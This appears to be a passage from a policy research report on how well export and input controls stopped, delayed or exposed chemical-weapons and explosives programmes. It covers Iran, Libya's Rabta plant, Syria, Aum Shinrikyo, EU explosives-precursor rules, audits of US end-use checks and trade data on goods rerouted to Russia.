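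Iran used middlemen too. Tucker also reconstructs the case of Peter Walaschek, a German who arranged shipments of precursors to Iran. In January 1989 authorities arrested a London-based arms dealer for trying to buy 500 sarin bombs for Iran. Iran also sought a pesticide plant that would have processed a key nerve agent precursor. At the United States' request, the Dutch government blocked a Dutch subsidiary of a British company from building the plant. Swiss and Italian firms then withdrew from talks under American pressure, and by early 1990 European diplomats believed that construction had stopped.

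The plant is one of the clearest cases of a control that prevented something, because each replacement supplier also pulled out. General chemical controls weren't enough, because officials had to recognize what this particular plant was for and persuade companies in several countries to refuse the work.

In 1998 an Iranian official admitted that Iran had once possessed chemical weapons, but said it ended the program after the ceasefire with Iraq. According to NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview*, there is insufficient evidence that Iran used them in the war. Iran's program appears to have been much smaller than Iraq's, and it had to do most of its buying under tighter controls. But Iran's late start and political reluctance could explain the difference just as well as the controls.

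### Imhausen and Rabta

The Rabta plant in Libya is a better test of export controls than Iraq's early plants, because much of the work took place after West Germany began requiring export licenses for equipment in 1984. The main contractor for the production system was Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company that was struggling to survive. It took its orders from a contractor named Barbouti, who seemed to have close ties to the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi.

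Imhausen called the Libyan project Pharma 150 and built a real factory with the same name in Hong Kong as a cover. Several suppliers said they believed their equipment was going to Hong Kong. The state-owned company Salzgitter at first denied drawing up the plans for Rabta, although it had met several times with Imhausen about construction in Libya. Helms told the Senate that 45 Salzgitter engineers had designed the plant.

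An Antwerp trading company is believed to have shipped building materials and chemicals to Libya on a vessel whose declared destination was Hong Kong. Belgium required no license for precursors in transit, and its customs officers physically checked no more than 2 percent of shipments. If they chose shipments at random, a trafficker who sent 20 would have had at most about a one-in-three chance of having any of them inspected. Belgian police arrested the company's owner in January 1989, but prosecutors could charge him only with fraud and forgery.

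West Germany had stronger customs powers, but its licensing office had about 80 staff for some 80,000 applications a year, or four or five per person every working day. Few of the staff had the technical knowledge to assess a chemical plant.

Intelligence agencies warned the government. When the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, demanded to know who had learned what and when, the government responded with its *Bericht der Bundesregierung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (1989). Helms put a condensed chronology from it into the Senate record. The West German intelligence service first reported in April 1980 that German experts were helping Libya develop a chemical weapons plant. The embassy in Moscow later passed on a report that named Imhausen, mentioned Hong Kong and said that a state-owned German firm was involved. The chronology dates that report to July 1984 but lists it between December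 1984 and January 1986, so the correct year may be 1985.

In June 1987 an allied intelligence service reported that a plant near Rabta was almost complete, and German satellite analysis supported this in August. The United States named Imhausen in a diplomatic note in May 1988. Chancellor Helmut Kohl received his first briefing on October 20, 1988, and Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher reportedly did not learn of the note until January 1989.

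Helms attributed the inaction to officials who knew that their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the opposition politician Norbert Gansel told the Bundestag that Kohl had encouraged "the business of death". Officials also had a better reason for caution, because the intelligence service had believed for more than five years that Libya was making mustard agent at a different site, Abu Kammash, and withdrew that assessment only a week before Kohl's briefing. Zanders suggests that American hostility to Libya, including the bombing of Tripoli in 1986, probably made German officials more skeptical too. But neither point explains why nobody thoroughly investigated a company that informants had named years earlier.

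### Prosecution, new laws and Tarhuna

The West German government claimed that it first learned of German involvement at Rabta in 1988, but in February 1989 it admitted that it had known earlier, according to JTA's *W. Germany confesses, now says it knew of gas plant in 1980*. Police arrested Imhausen's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, that May. In June 1990 he pleaded guilty to tax evasion and to breaking the export law, but still maintained that the plant was for making medicines. JTA's *Executive admits he knew in 1986 firm helped Libya with poison gas* reports that he was sentenced to five years and that three other executives later went on trial.

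The first legal changes took effect in April 1989, and that October West Germany added another 17 chemicals to its licensing list. It also barred its citizens from working at Rabta. A broader bill proposed prison terms of two to 15 years for Germans who worked on chemical weapons abroad. The governing Christian Democrats wanted shorter sentences, and the bill missed its January 1990 deadline. By the early 1990s German law covered precursors, dual-use equipment and other kinds of help to foreign chemical weapons projects.

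One of the early changes, in April 1989, required an export license for process control systems, but only if they were going to Rabta. The government told the Bundestag that a system sent to Hong Kong had therefore needed no license. The rule also would not have covered a new plant if the customer built one at another site.

Libya later built a tunnel complex at Tarhuna, 65 kilometers south of Tripoli. In a parliamentary question printed in the German government's *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996), Green politicians raised an allegation that three Germans had supplied the complex. The three allegedly bought several Siemens control systems through a web of companies between 1990 and 1993 and delivered them to Libya, which could use them to make poison gas in the tunnels. If this is true, Libya could still buy German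 equipment through intermediaries after the scandal and the first reforms. The move to Tarhuna would then be a case of displacement to a new site, although Libya more likely dug the tunnels out of fear of an American air strike than because of export law.

### Whether controls delayed, raised the cost of or reduced production

There is good evidence that Iraq's costs rose, but higher costs alone probably had little effect. A government at war with oil money to spend doesn't respond to prices as a drug user might. The shortages mattered more. The gap before van Anraat's first delivery may have slowed production of mustard agent in 1984 and 1985, but it did not stop the attacks of 1987 and 1988. UNSCOM, the first UN inspection body, reported in an account reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies that Iraq used only about 70 percent of the key precursors it obtained, so lasting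 shortages can't have affected all of them.

Controls may have had more effect on Iraq's biological weapons program, which failed to buy large fermenters for a dedicated plant. But they came too late to keep suitable equipment out of the country, and Iraq instead took equipment from civilian laboratories and used a foreign-built vaccine factory.

Libya produced much less chemical agent than intelligence agencies had feared. In 1987 they predicted that the plant at Rabta would soon be able to make 1 to 3 tons of sarin a day. In March 1990 an American official said the plant had become operational only at the end of 1989. American military intelligence estimated it had made up to 30 tons of mustard agent, less than 2 percent of what Iraq had used. West German intelligence doubted that the plant could make nerve agents at all, and reported that makeshift production methods had badly corroded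 the equipment.

Public exposure probably did more to cause these problems than licensing did, because Imhausen had already evaded the licensing rules. German firms officially withdrew after the scandal, although a former head of Israeli military intelligence claimed that dozens of engineers stayed on privately. The early forecasts may also have been wrong, as they were about Abu Kammash, so the gap between forecast and actual output doesn't measure the delay.

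While Rabta was unfinished, Libya obtained chemical weapons from another government. In 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found mustard agent in 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs with Persian markings. The Wilson Center says this confirms reports from 1987 that Iran had traded chemical weapons to Libya for sea mines or missiles. It also accepts that Libya dropped Iranian chemical bombs on forces in Chad, though Zanders, writing before the discovery, noted that no independent source had confirmed any chemical attack there. The transfer is now hard to dispute, and it undermines the belief, common at the time, that nobody traded in finished chemical munitions. Controls on precursors and production equipment would not have prevented such a trade.

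The surviving records are more complete for programs that were exposed. Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, whereas Iran's internal records remain closed to researchers. Even for Iraq, UNMOVIC left out suppliers' names. The newspaper Dawn reported that Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said the firms could be valuable sources of information. Some governments were slow to answer inspectors' questions or refused to say how much they had helped. In the German government's *Deutsche Zulieferungen an die Chemiewaffenprogramme* (2015), ministers said they were still very interested in finding out whether German companies had illegally supplied chemical weapons programs in Syria, Iraq and elsewhere.

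Sales that governments prevented are harder to trace. The Dutch government received a guarantee of confidentiality when it blocked the Iranian plant, and Zanders considered such quiet interventions far more effective than prosecutions. If other interventions stayed secret, the public record understates what controls achieved. It also omits any brokers investigators never found.

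## Case histories of Iran, Syria, Aum Shinrikyo and home-made explosives

Iran kept buying chemicals and equipment abroad after its war with Iraq ended in 1988, although the United States and several European governments by then required export licenses for the main precursors. Iran Watch names firms in China, India and Russia as the primary suppliers. None of these countries belonged to the Australia Group at the time (India joined in 2018), so trade seems to have moved to places the group's rules didn't cover. But the evidence comes largely from US sanctions notices and intelligence reports, which may cover sellers in allied countries less thoroughly because those sellers' own governments could prosecute them.

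### Iran's later suppliers

Iran Watch gives quantities for six of the larger transactions:

| When | Seller's country | Tons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | United States, through a West German company | 210 | 90 reportedly arrived, and US customs intercepted 120 |
| 1989 | India | 60 | Reportedly sold |
| 1990–95 | Israel | 150 | An Israeli court convicted the seller in 1998 |
| 1998 | China | 500 | Reportedly supplied |
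| By 2003 | South Africa | 120 | The government prosecuted the exporter |
| 2006 | China | 2 | Chinese customs stopped the shipment |

Authorities stopped about 122 of these 1,042 tons, or 12 percent. That percentage is a poor measure of success because the list omits sales that nobody discovered and orders that sellers refused, and nearly half of the total comes from one unconfirmed report. The list does show that Iran could find sellers on four continents over two decades.

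Iran also tried to make the controlled equipment itself. A Chinese company, Jiangsu Yongli, reportedly helped it build a factory for chemical production equipment. The United States sanctioned the company in 1997 and again in 2001, the second time reportedly for getting the factory running. Such sanctions typically last two years and mainly cut a firm off from US government contracts, aid and export licenses, so they matter little to a firm that does no business in the United States. The 1997 sanctions also named a Chinese trader, Chen Qingchang, and in 2005 an American official complained that China had still not been able to stop him.

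Chinese customs did stop the 2006 shipment, reportedly after a tip from the US embassy. As with the pesticide plant that the Dutch government blocked in the 1980s, someone had to tell officials which transaction to look for.

The American allegations are uncertain. The State Department can impose sanctions without proving its case in court, and the United States has been wrong about Iranian purchases before. In 1993 it claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying precursors to Iran, but inspectors found none on board. Estimates of Iran's stockpile also fell sharply, from between several hundred and several thousand metric tons around 2001 to what the Director of National Intelligence described in December 2006 as "a small, covert CW stockpile". Either Iran got rid of most of its weapons or it never had that many. When the United States declared Iran in breach of the Chemical Weapons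 Convention in 2018, it cited the old transfer to Libya, undeclared riot control agents and undeclared production facilities.

Iran's program shows signs of delay, if the intelligence was right. In 2000 the CIA thought that Iran still depended on foreign suppliers but was "rapidly approaching self-sufficiency". Three years later it reported that Iran was still looking for the technology and training to make nerve agents on its own. A country with oil revenue and a program dating from 1983 had apparently not mastered the whole process after twenty years. Export controls may have contributed to the delay, but so may Iran's decision to join the Convention in 1997, or a lack of urgency once the war was over.

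### Syria

Syria also built its arsenal with foreign help. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that British companies had sold Syria several hundred tons of precursors between 1983 and 1986, and that these had probably gone into nerve agents. Iran may have helped later. According to Iran Watch, American diplomats reportedly said in 2006 that Iran planned to help build Syrian plants able to make tens to hundreds of tons of precursors. German intelligence also reported that Iran cooperated with the Syrian agency that developed chemical weapons. If these reports are true, Iran passed on abilities it had acquired while other governments were trying to restrict its purchases.

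Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical agents and precursors. Export controls had therefore not stopped Syria from building a large arsenal, although without them it might have built the arsenal sooner or made it bigger. An international mission removed the declared chemicals by June 2014, and contractors finished destroying them in January 2016.

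The declaration was incomplete. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian government used sarin again in April 2017. They also held it responsible for several attacks with chlorine, which industry uses in huge amounts and cities need for water treatment. Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules. Using it as a weapon is illegal, but no government could realistically cut off another country's supply.

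Syria's use of chlorine is a clear case of displacement by method, and the substitute was less deadly. The worst chlorine attack that investigators attributed to the government, at Douma in 2018, killed 43 people, far fewer than sarin killed in 2013. But Syria turned to chlorine after giving up most of its declared stockpile, so disarmament probably explains the change better than export controls do.

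European exporters meanwhile continued to sell Syria ordinary industrial chemicals, some of which now required a license. In 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian firms of shipping about 170 tons of chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without licenses between 2014 and 2016. The chemicals included a common solvent that can also serve as a nerve agent precursor. The firms said they hadn't known they needed licenses. No public evidence shows that the solvent reached a weapons program, so the case is better evidence of a licensing failure than of a contribution to Syria's attacks. The shipments continued for over two years. Belgian customs officers had previously missed chemicals bound for Libya in the 1980s.

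### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that expected an apocalypse, had plenty of money but no state backing. According to a 1995 US Senate staff report, available online from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the sect signed a three-year contract for airtime on Russian state radio at $800,000 a year. Its Russian recruits were mostly university students, who reportedly favored physics, chemistry and biology when the sect asked what they wanted to study.

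According to the Senate chronology, also on the FAS site, Aum began work on chemical agents in 1993. In June 1994, at most 18 months later, its members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. They attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that 13 people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured.

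*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest study of the sect's attempts to make weapons and the difficulties it ran into. The research drew on long interviews with important members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum bought its chemicals through companies it controlled and much of its equipment off the shelf. Japan belonged to the Australia Group, but export licensing doesn't cover domestic sales, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well chemical controls work against a wealthy group, and better evidence of what such a group can do when the controls cover only foreign trade. Authorities caught Aum once abroad, in Australia, where two members pleaded guilty in September 1993 to carrying dangerous chemicals on an airplane, but the work in Japan continued.

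Technical failure limited the harm Aum did more than any control did. Aum built a plant it hoped would make sarin by the ton, but never got it working reliably. Its biological weapons program failed altogether, although Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the group. Richard Danzig, who led research on Aum, thought biological weapons required more practical experience than the group had. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He considered chemical weapons more accessible to people with the right training. Because the biological program lacked skill more than materials, a limit on purchases would have restricted something Aum already had enough of.

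Exposure also disrupted Aum's sarin production. Police investigating the Matsumoto attack traced purchases of sarin ingredients to companies connected with Aum. On January 1, 1995, the newspaper *Yomiuri* reported that investigators had found sarin residue near the sect's compound. Aum then destroyed most of its stock and shut down production, so its chemists had to make a small batch in a hurry for the subway attack. That batch was impure, and a purer one could have killed many more people.

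But exposure without arrests also did harm. Aum's leaders ordered the subway attack partly to disrupt a police raid they were expecting. Police raided the sect's buildings within two days of the attack, more than eleven weeks after the newspaper report.

### Europe's rules on explosives precursors

People can often buy the ingredients for home-made explosives in ordinary shops. From September 2014 the European Union restricted public access to some of these chemicals above set concentrations. Each member state could ban sales to the public, license buyers or register purchases. Shops also had to report suspicious transactions, including those involving a second list of chemicals that anyone could still buy.

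The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) found that fewer restricted products were on sale after the rules took effect, partly because some companies withdrew them. In some countries with licensing, consumers had trouble finding the chemicals. Several countries also reported far fewer police cases involving explosives precursors.

Terrorists still obtained restricted chemicals, in several cases by buying them legally, or at least without stealing them. Some buyers in recent attacks had falsely claimed to be professionals, and others had bought online, where checks were weaker. The Commission also reported that terrorists were developing new recipes, at least partly to get around the restrictions.

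This is fairly weak evidence either way. Deaths in terrorist attacks that involved explosives rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, soon after the rules took effect, but the rise of the Islamic State group could have caused that increase even if the rules helped. The drop in police cases could also have had other causes, and the Commission did not compare countries with and without the rules. It also withheld details of most incidents to avoid revealing vulnerabilities. The US National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) called the European evidence preliminary.

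The rules were also slow to change. In April 2018 the Commission proposed restricting two more chemicals that were widely sold and could be used in explosives. The regulation passed in 2019 but did not apply until February 2021, almost three years after the proposal. EUbusiness reports that governments must now screen license applicants, including by checking for criminal records.

National rules still differ, with bans in at least 16 member states and licensing in others, including Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). The Commission was still evaluating the 2019 regulation in November 2025, and it evidently still regards substitution as an open problem. In its consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, it asked how serious a threat alternative precursors posed. The planned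 revision might extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff*, a Norwegian summary.

### Substitution by bombers

The clearest historical case of substitution comes from Northern Ireland. According to a National Academies committee, when Britain controlled individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and caused as much damage as before. The committee therefore advised against a proposed US program that covered only one chemical. It ranked 28 chemicals by priority and recommended rules that would cover several at once.

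Even a rule covering all 28 would leave other materials available. A large majority of explosives incidents in the United States involve commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks material, perhaps because they are easy to buy legally. The committee also warned that terrorists could turn to knives, guns or vehicles. That switch would reduce harm only if the bomb would have done more damage, and a truck driven into a crowd can kill more people than a badly made bomb.

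The American record also shows that counting rare attacks can mislead. By 2018 there had been no bombing in the United States on the scale of the 1995 Oklahoma City attack, as the National Academies note, even though the country had no general controls on retail sales of these chemicals. If Congress had banned such sales in 1996, many people would probably have credited the ban with preventing another attack of that size.

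### Detection as a separate benefit

Defenders of input controls reply that a control can be useful even when it doesn't stop the buyer, because the attempt to buy creates evidence. In 2015 a German shop reported a suspicious purchase, which helped police stop what the European Commission describes as a planned attack on a Frankfurt bicycle race. A court later convicted the main suspect of weapons offenses but did not find the plan for an attack proven. The Commission says reports from businesses have helped stop several attacks, and a count of refused sales would not include these cases.

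A person who needs several ingredients gives sellers several chances to notice something suspicious. If each of five purchases has an independent 10 percent chance of prompting a report, the chance of at least one report is 41 percent. Police also have to recognize that report among the mistaken ones. If shops made a million lawful sales a year and wrongly reported one in a thousand, police would receive 1,000 mistaken reports a year. If there were also one such plot a year, they would receive a report about it in about two years out of five.

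Shops can't report sales of explosives precursors they don't recognize, and research in one member state found that many retailers didn't know they were selling them. The Commission also found that reporting varied widely between countries.

Registers of buyers work less well against terrorists planning suicide attacks, who had no difficulty giving their real names. In many cases investigators found the purchases in a register only afterward. The records can still help police find accomplices or suppliers, but they prevent the attack only if someone checks them in time. A ban may stop the purchase, but it also removes the sale that would have left a record. American police complained of a similar trade-off when electronic tracking systems began blocking sales of cold medicine. The National Academies' committee compared bans, licenses, registers and voluntary measures, and could not find one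 that was best overall.

### Whom the controls stopped, delayed or exposed

Iran and Syria were the hardest to stop because, as states, they could pay brokers, wait years for a delivery and ask another government for help. Detection affected them mainly through their suppliers, who, unlike the buyers, could go to prison or lose business. Alcolac International, the American supplier in the 1987–88 shipments to Iran, pleaded guilty to selling a mustard agent precursor that it knew, or had reason to know, wasn't going to Singapore, the stated destination. By then, 90 tons had reportedly reached Iran.

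Detection may matter more against a wealthy group than against a state, because police can raid the group's buildings. Aum could have paid almost any price for its chemicals, but it couldn't continue production once it thought investigators were close. Requiring domestic sellers to report large or unusual orders might have exposed the sect before the Matsumoto attack, though its companies could have given a plausible commercial reason for the orders, as Iraq did by citing pesticide production.

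Lone attackers and small cells should be the easiest to stop, since one refused sale or one report can end their plans. The evidence for this is also the thinnest, because deterrence is hard to observe. Some have still carried out attacks. In 2017 an 18-year-old acting alone took a homemade bomb onto a London train at Parsons Green. It only partly exploded, and nobody died. The Commission says that some recent attackers had guidance from experienced bomb-makers, which suggests that lack of skill limits lone attackers as it limited Aum. A control that forces an inexperienced person to use an unfamiliar recipe might therefore save lives even if it doesn't prevent the attempt, but neither the Commission nor the National Academies tested whether bombs failed more often after restrictions.

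## Audits of end-use checks

Iraq's chemical weapons program posed as a pesticide agency, and exporters and licensing officials mostly had only documents to judge it by. In an end-use check, someone visits the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for these checks on American dual-use goods, and the Commerce Department's inspector general published two critical audits of them in 2026. The bureau visits very few buyers, and it often failed to act when a visit had an unfavorable result.

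### One check from start to finish

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, including one on a company reportedly based in Hong Kong.

For a check like this, a specialist first searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky transactions, then asks a supervisor to approve the choice. The bureau already refuses licenses for high-risk goods bound for Russia and Belarus, so specialists look mainly for goods that a buyer elsewhere could send on to those countries. An export control officer posted abroad then arranges a visit with the help of the embassy and the host government, and looks for the goods at the site.

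The officer then recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the license and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or couldn't be found.

The Hong Kong company didn't respond to the request for a check and had no premises in the city. The trip report led to a recommendation to put it on the Unverified List, which names buyers whose legitimacy the bureau couldn't confirm. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, a guide for exporters, a listed buyer can no longer receive goods under exceptions to the license rules, and every shipment to it requires a special statement. But nobody nominated the company for the list, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

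After an unfavorable rating, the specialist is also supposed to add the buyer to an internal watch list, which brings closer screening of later license applications, and open an investigative lead, which can become an administrative or criminal case. The penalty can be large. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems settled for $95 million over exports of chip design software and hardware to Chinese parties on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 doesn't say whether an end-use check played any part in that case.

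### Selection and follow-up

In fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus. The bureau rated 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

The eight specialists who selected these checks used different methods. One searched the past 12 months of transactions, and another searched up to five years. Most didn't say whether they used the bureau's targeting guide, and one wasn't familiar with it. They searched millions of shipping records by hand in spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". A 2020 audit had already criticized the inconsistent selection. The bureau promised written procedures, but the guides it produced cover only data entry.

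The auditors also found that 111 of the 157 checks they examined lacked supporting documents in the bureau's system. Specialists later supplied documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't find any, not even the officer's trip report. A supervisor who sets the final rating may therefore never see the evidence for it.

Follow-up was worse for unverified buyers than for unfavorable ones. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. Specialists promptly added the buyers from only 26 of the 94 unverified checks to the watch list. They took between two months and a year to add the buyers from another 30 checks and more than a year for 23, and they never added those from the remaining 15. They made 19 of the entries only after the auditors asked about them.

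The bureau also opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus during the period and had closed only seven. Such cases generally take four to five years, so the low number of closures may not indicate weak enforcement. The audit doesn't report how many of the cases began with an end-use check. The auditors had planned to assess how the bureau handles violations, but dropped this plan because seven closed cases were too few.

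In June, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) described similar problems with checks on exports to China and Hong Kong. The bureau approved 642 post-shipment checks there between fiscal 2020 and 2024, but nobody carried out 23 of them. Specialists left another 76 open past the deadline of five or ten days, depending on the result, half of them for more than a year. As a result, 13 checks with bad results had not led to a watch list entry. Managers learned about these problems from the auditors, partly because the bureau's tracking system can't send reminders.

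The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth only about $1.75 million in total, though price is a poor guide to a component's military value.

The bureau accepted both recommendations in the June audit, which would require supervisors to follow each check until it closes. It disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, because the auditors had examined only one part of that enforcement. It accepted four of the six recommendations in the May audit. One it rejected was to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that a fixed number would encourage staff to rush. This argument is not very convincing, since an estimate doesn't have to become a quota, and the auditors pointed out that the bureau already sets yearly targets.

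### The odds of catching a diverter

According to both audits, the bureau checks less than 1 percent of exports. The share for China and Hong Kong was far lower, at about one export in 33,000 in fiscal 2022 and one in 8,000 in fiscal 2023, the highest share in the five years.

Even if inspectors checked 1 percent of shipments at random, someone who diverted 50 shipments would face only about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one check. A check doesn't always expose a diversion. If it did so half the time, the chance of detection would fall to about 22 percent. At the 2023 rate for China and Hong Kong, the chance of at least one check on 50 shipments is only about 0.6 percent.

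In its reply to the May audit, the bureau objected to comparisons with total exports, because most American exports are outside its authority and many others, such as farm goods, are harmless. The objection is fair, and it changes the arithmetic a lot. Suppose only 1 percent of the exports to China and Hong Kong in 2023 deserved attention, and specialists picked all of their checks from that group. Each shipment in the group would have had about a 1.2 percent chance of a check, and a diverter who sent 50 would have had a 47 percent chance of at least one check. Good targeting can therefore make up for very low coverage, but specialists must recognize the risky shipments, and the bureau had given them no consistent method for doing so.

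### Why an unfavorable rate is not a diversion rate

Targeting also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose buyers divert 100 of 10,000 shipments. Specialists select 200 suspicious shipments, which include 40 of the diverted ones, and inspectors expose all 40. The unfavorable rate is 20 percent, but the diversion rate is 1 percent, and 60 diverted shipments go undetected. If a bigger budget the next year pays for 600 checks and inspectors expose 60 diversions, the unfavorable rate drops to 10 percent even though inspectors found more diversions. Any program that targets its checks has this problem, including customer checks by AI developers.

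The share of Russia-related checks with an unfavorable result rose from 1 percent in fiscal 2022 to 7 percent in fiscal 2023. Diversion may have increased as the new controls took hold, or specialists may have become better at finding it. The bureau told the auditors that almost 20 percent of these checks had a result other than favorable, and that this showed the checks were effective. But most of that 20 percent were unverified, meaning an officer failed to establish what had happened to the goods.

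The State Department runs a separate program, Blue Lantern, for exports of military goods that it licenses itself. In fiscal 2024 the program closed 341 cases and found 123 of them, or 36 percent, unfavorable. In fiscal 2025 it closed slightly more and found 27 percent unfavorable. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists the leading reasons that the department gave in its annual reports:

| Reason for an unfavorable result | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
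|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information or unreliable buyer | 27 | 29 |
| Unlicensed party | 22 | Not listed |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| No confirmation of the order or delivery | 10 | 20 |
| Unauthorized re-export or transfer | 4 | Not listed |
| No confirmation that the buyer exists | 1 | 9 |

Only four of the 2024 findings were for sending goods on without permission. In fiscal 2022, the program identified three unauthorized transfers and documented no diversion among its 67 unfavorable cases, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. These low counts don't show that diversion is rare, because the most common reason for an unfavorable finding in both 2024 and 2025 was a buyer's refusal to cooperate, and a buyer who refuses may have something to hide.

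Regional rates are even less reliable because they depend on so few cases. The unfavorable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent to 50 percent in a year, but the region had only about six new checks in fiscal 2024 and 16 in fiscal 2025. With six checks, a single unfavorable result produces a rate of 16.7 percent.

A favorable rating has limits too, since the buyer can sell the goods a week after the visit. GAO also notes that a check on a freight forwarder might confirm that the company passes goods on properly without establishing where they end up. Such a check could miss the diversion of goods that travel through several countries.

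The bureau could estimate the rate of diversion directly by choosing some of its checks at random from a high-risk category. If 300 random checks found six diversions, the estimated rate would be 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. The bureau would catch fewer violators that year, because those 300 checks would no longer go to the most suspicious buyers.

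### Staffing

During the period the May audit covers, the bureau had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad. Two agents based in the United States traveled to countries the officers didn't cover. A Senate report in December 2024 still counted 11 officers worldwide, according to Madhani and Boak (2024).

In fiscal 2025 the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, and the officers made about 88 percent of them. If there were still 11 officers, each averaged nearly three checks a week. That is a heavy load for someone who also has to arrange the visits, collect evidence and write reports. Congress has recently provided money to hire more officers.

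GAO found that the bureau lacked dedicated staff for end-use checks in the regions where firearms were most likely to be diverted, so it may rely on Commerce Department employees whose main job is to promote American exports. One of these employees could introduce an American manufacturer to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. The department agreed to address this conflict of interest.

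These checks became more important in 2025, when the bureau repealed its policy of generally refusing licenses for private firearms sales to 36 high-risk countries. It had adopted the policy in 2024, after a political assassination with a diverted American gun. In repealing it, the bureau argued that the policy gave markets to foreign manufacturers without benefiting national security.

The State Department relies mainly on embassy staff for end-use checks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the department's watch list grew to about 295,000 names in fiscal 2025. That year the department reviewed 173,514 possible matches with license applications and started just over 390 checks, or roughly one for every 445 matches. Many of those matches were probably coincidences of name, so this ratio exaggerates the shortfall.

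Follow-up also seems weak in a separate program for weapons that the US government itself transfers to other governments. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) explains that the State Department relies mostly on the Defense Department to notice possible violations. The Defense Department has flagged more than 150 incidents since 2019, but the State Department has reported only three violations to Congress, according to The Intercept (2025). Some of those incidents may not have been violations, but GAO also found that the State Department investigates them inconsistently.

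### Whether checks deter

A check made after export comes too late to stop that shipment. The bureau processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, but only 54 of its 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 took place before export. The value of the other 1,786 depends on whether they prevent later diversions, by keeping known violators from buying again or by discouraging others from trying.

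Keeping violators out requires adding them to the watch list, which specialists often did late or not at all. Even a prompt entry may achieve little if the people behind a front company can register another company.

There is no direct evidence on how many people the checks discourage. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the bureau has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance. The Blue Lantern rate fell from above 40 percent in fiscal 2019, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported, to 27 percent in fiscal 2025. This doesn't show that the checks discourage anyone, because a change in selection could have caused the whole fall.

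The Bureau of Industry and Security says its recent enforcement is "restoring the power of deterrence". Its administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but without the Cadence settlement the 2025 total would have been only about $13 million. Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million, and indictments rose from 112 to 162, but none of these figures measure how much diversion occurred.

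As in the Iranian and Syrian cases, the threat of detection probably affects exporters more than foreign buyers. Diaz Trade Law warns that an incomplete check on a customer can disrupt an exporter's sales even if nobody finds wrongdoing. This risk gives exporters a reason to investigate customers before shipping.

The threat of losing access to American goods may also help inspectors get in. Under a policy from October 2022, the bureau starts the process of adding a buyer to the Entity List if the buyer's government keeps blocking a check for 60 days after the buyer goes on the Unverified List. The bureau approved 62 checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023. But China also lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in the winter of 2022–23, which would have made visits easier even without the policy.

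## Trade data on goods rerouted to Russia and AI chips smuggled to China

Inspectors visit very few foreign buyers, but customs offices record almost every legal shipment. Economists have used these records to trace the goods that Western governments barred from export to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By the end of 2023, imports through other routes had replaced about half of what Russia had lost. Customs records reveal much less about smuggled AI chips, and the high end of the best estimate of how many reached China is more than five times the low end.

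### How trade records reveal rerouting

A legal shipment normally appears twice in trade statistics, as an export from one country and an import into another. Comparing the two entries, a method called mirror statistics, can reveal hidden trade. In 2017, for example, Ukraine blockaded its coal-rich Donbas region, part of which it no longer controlled. *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions* reports that Russia then recorded a sharp rise in coal imports from Ukraine, while Ukraine recorded no coal exports to Russia. The coal had probably come from the Donbas. Ukraine's coal imports from Russia also rose from almost nothing, so Ukraine was apparently buying back some of the blockaded coal.

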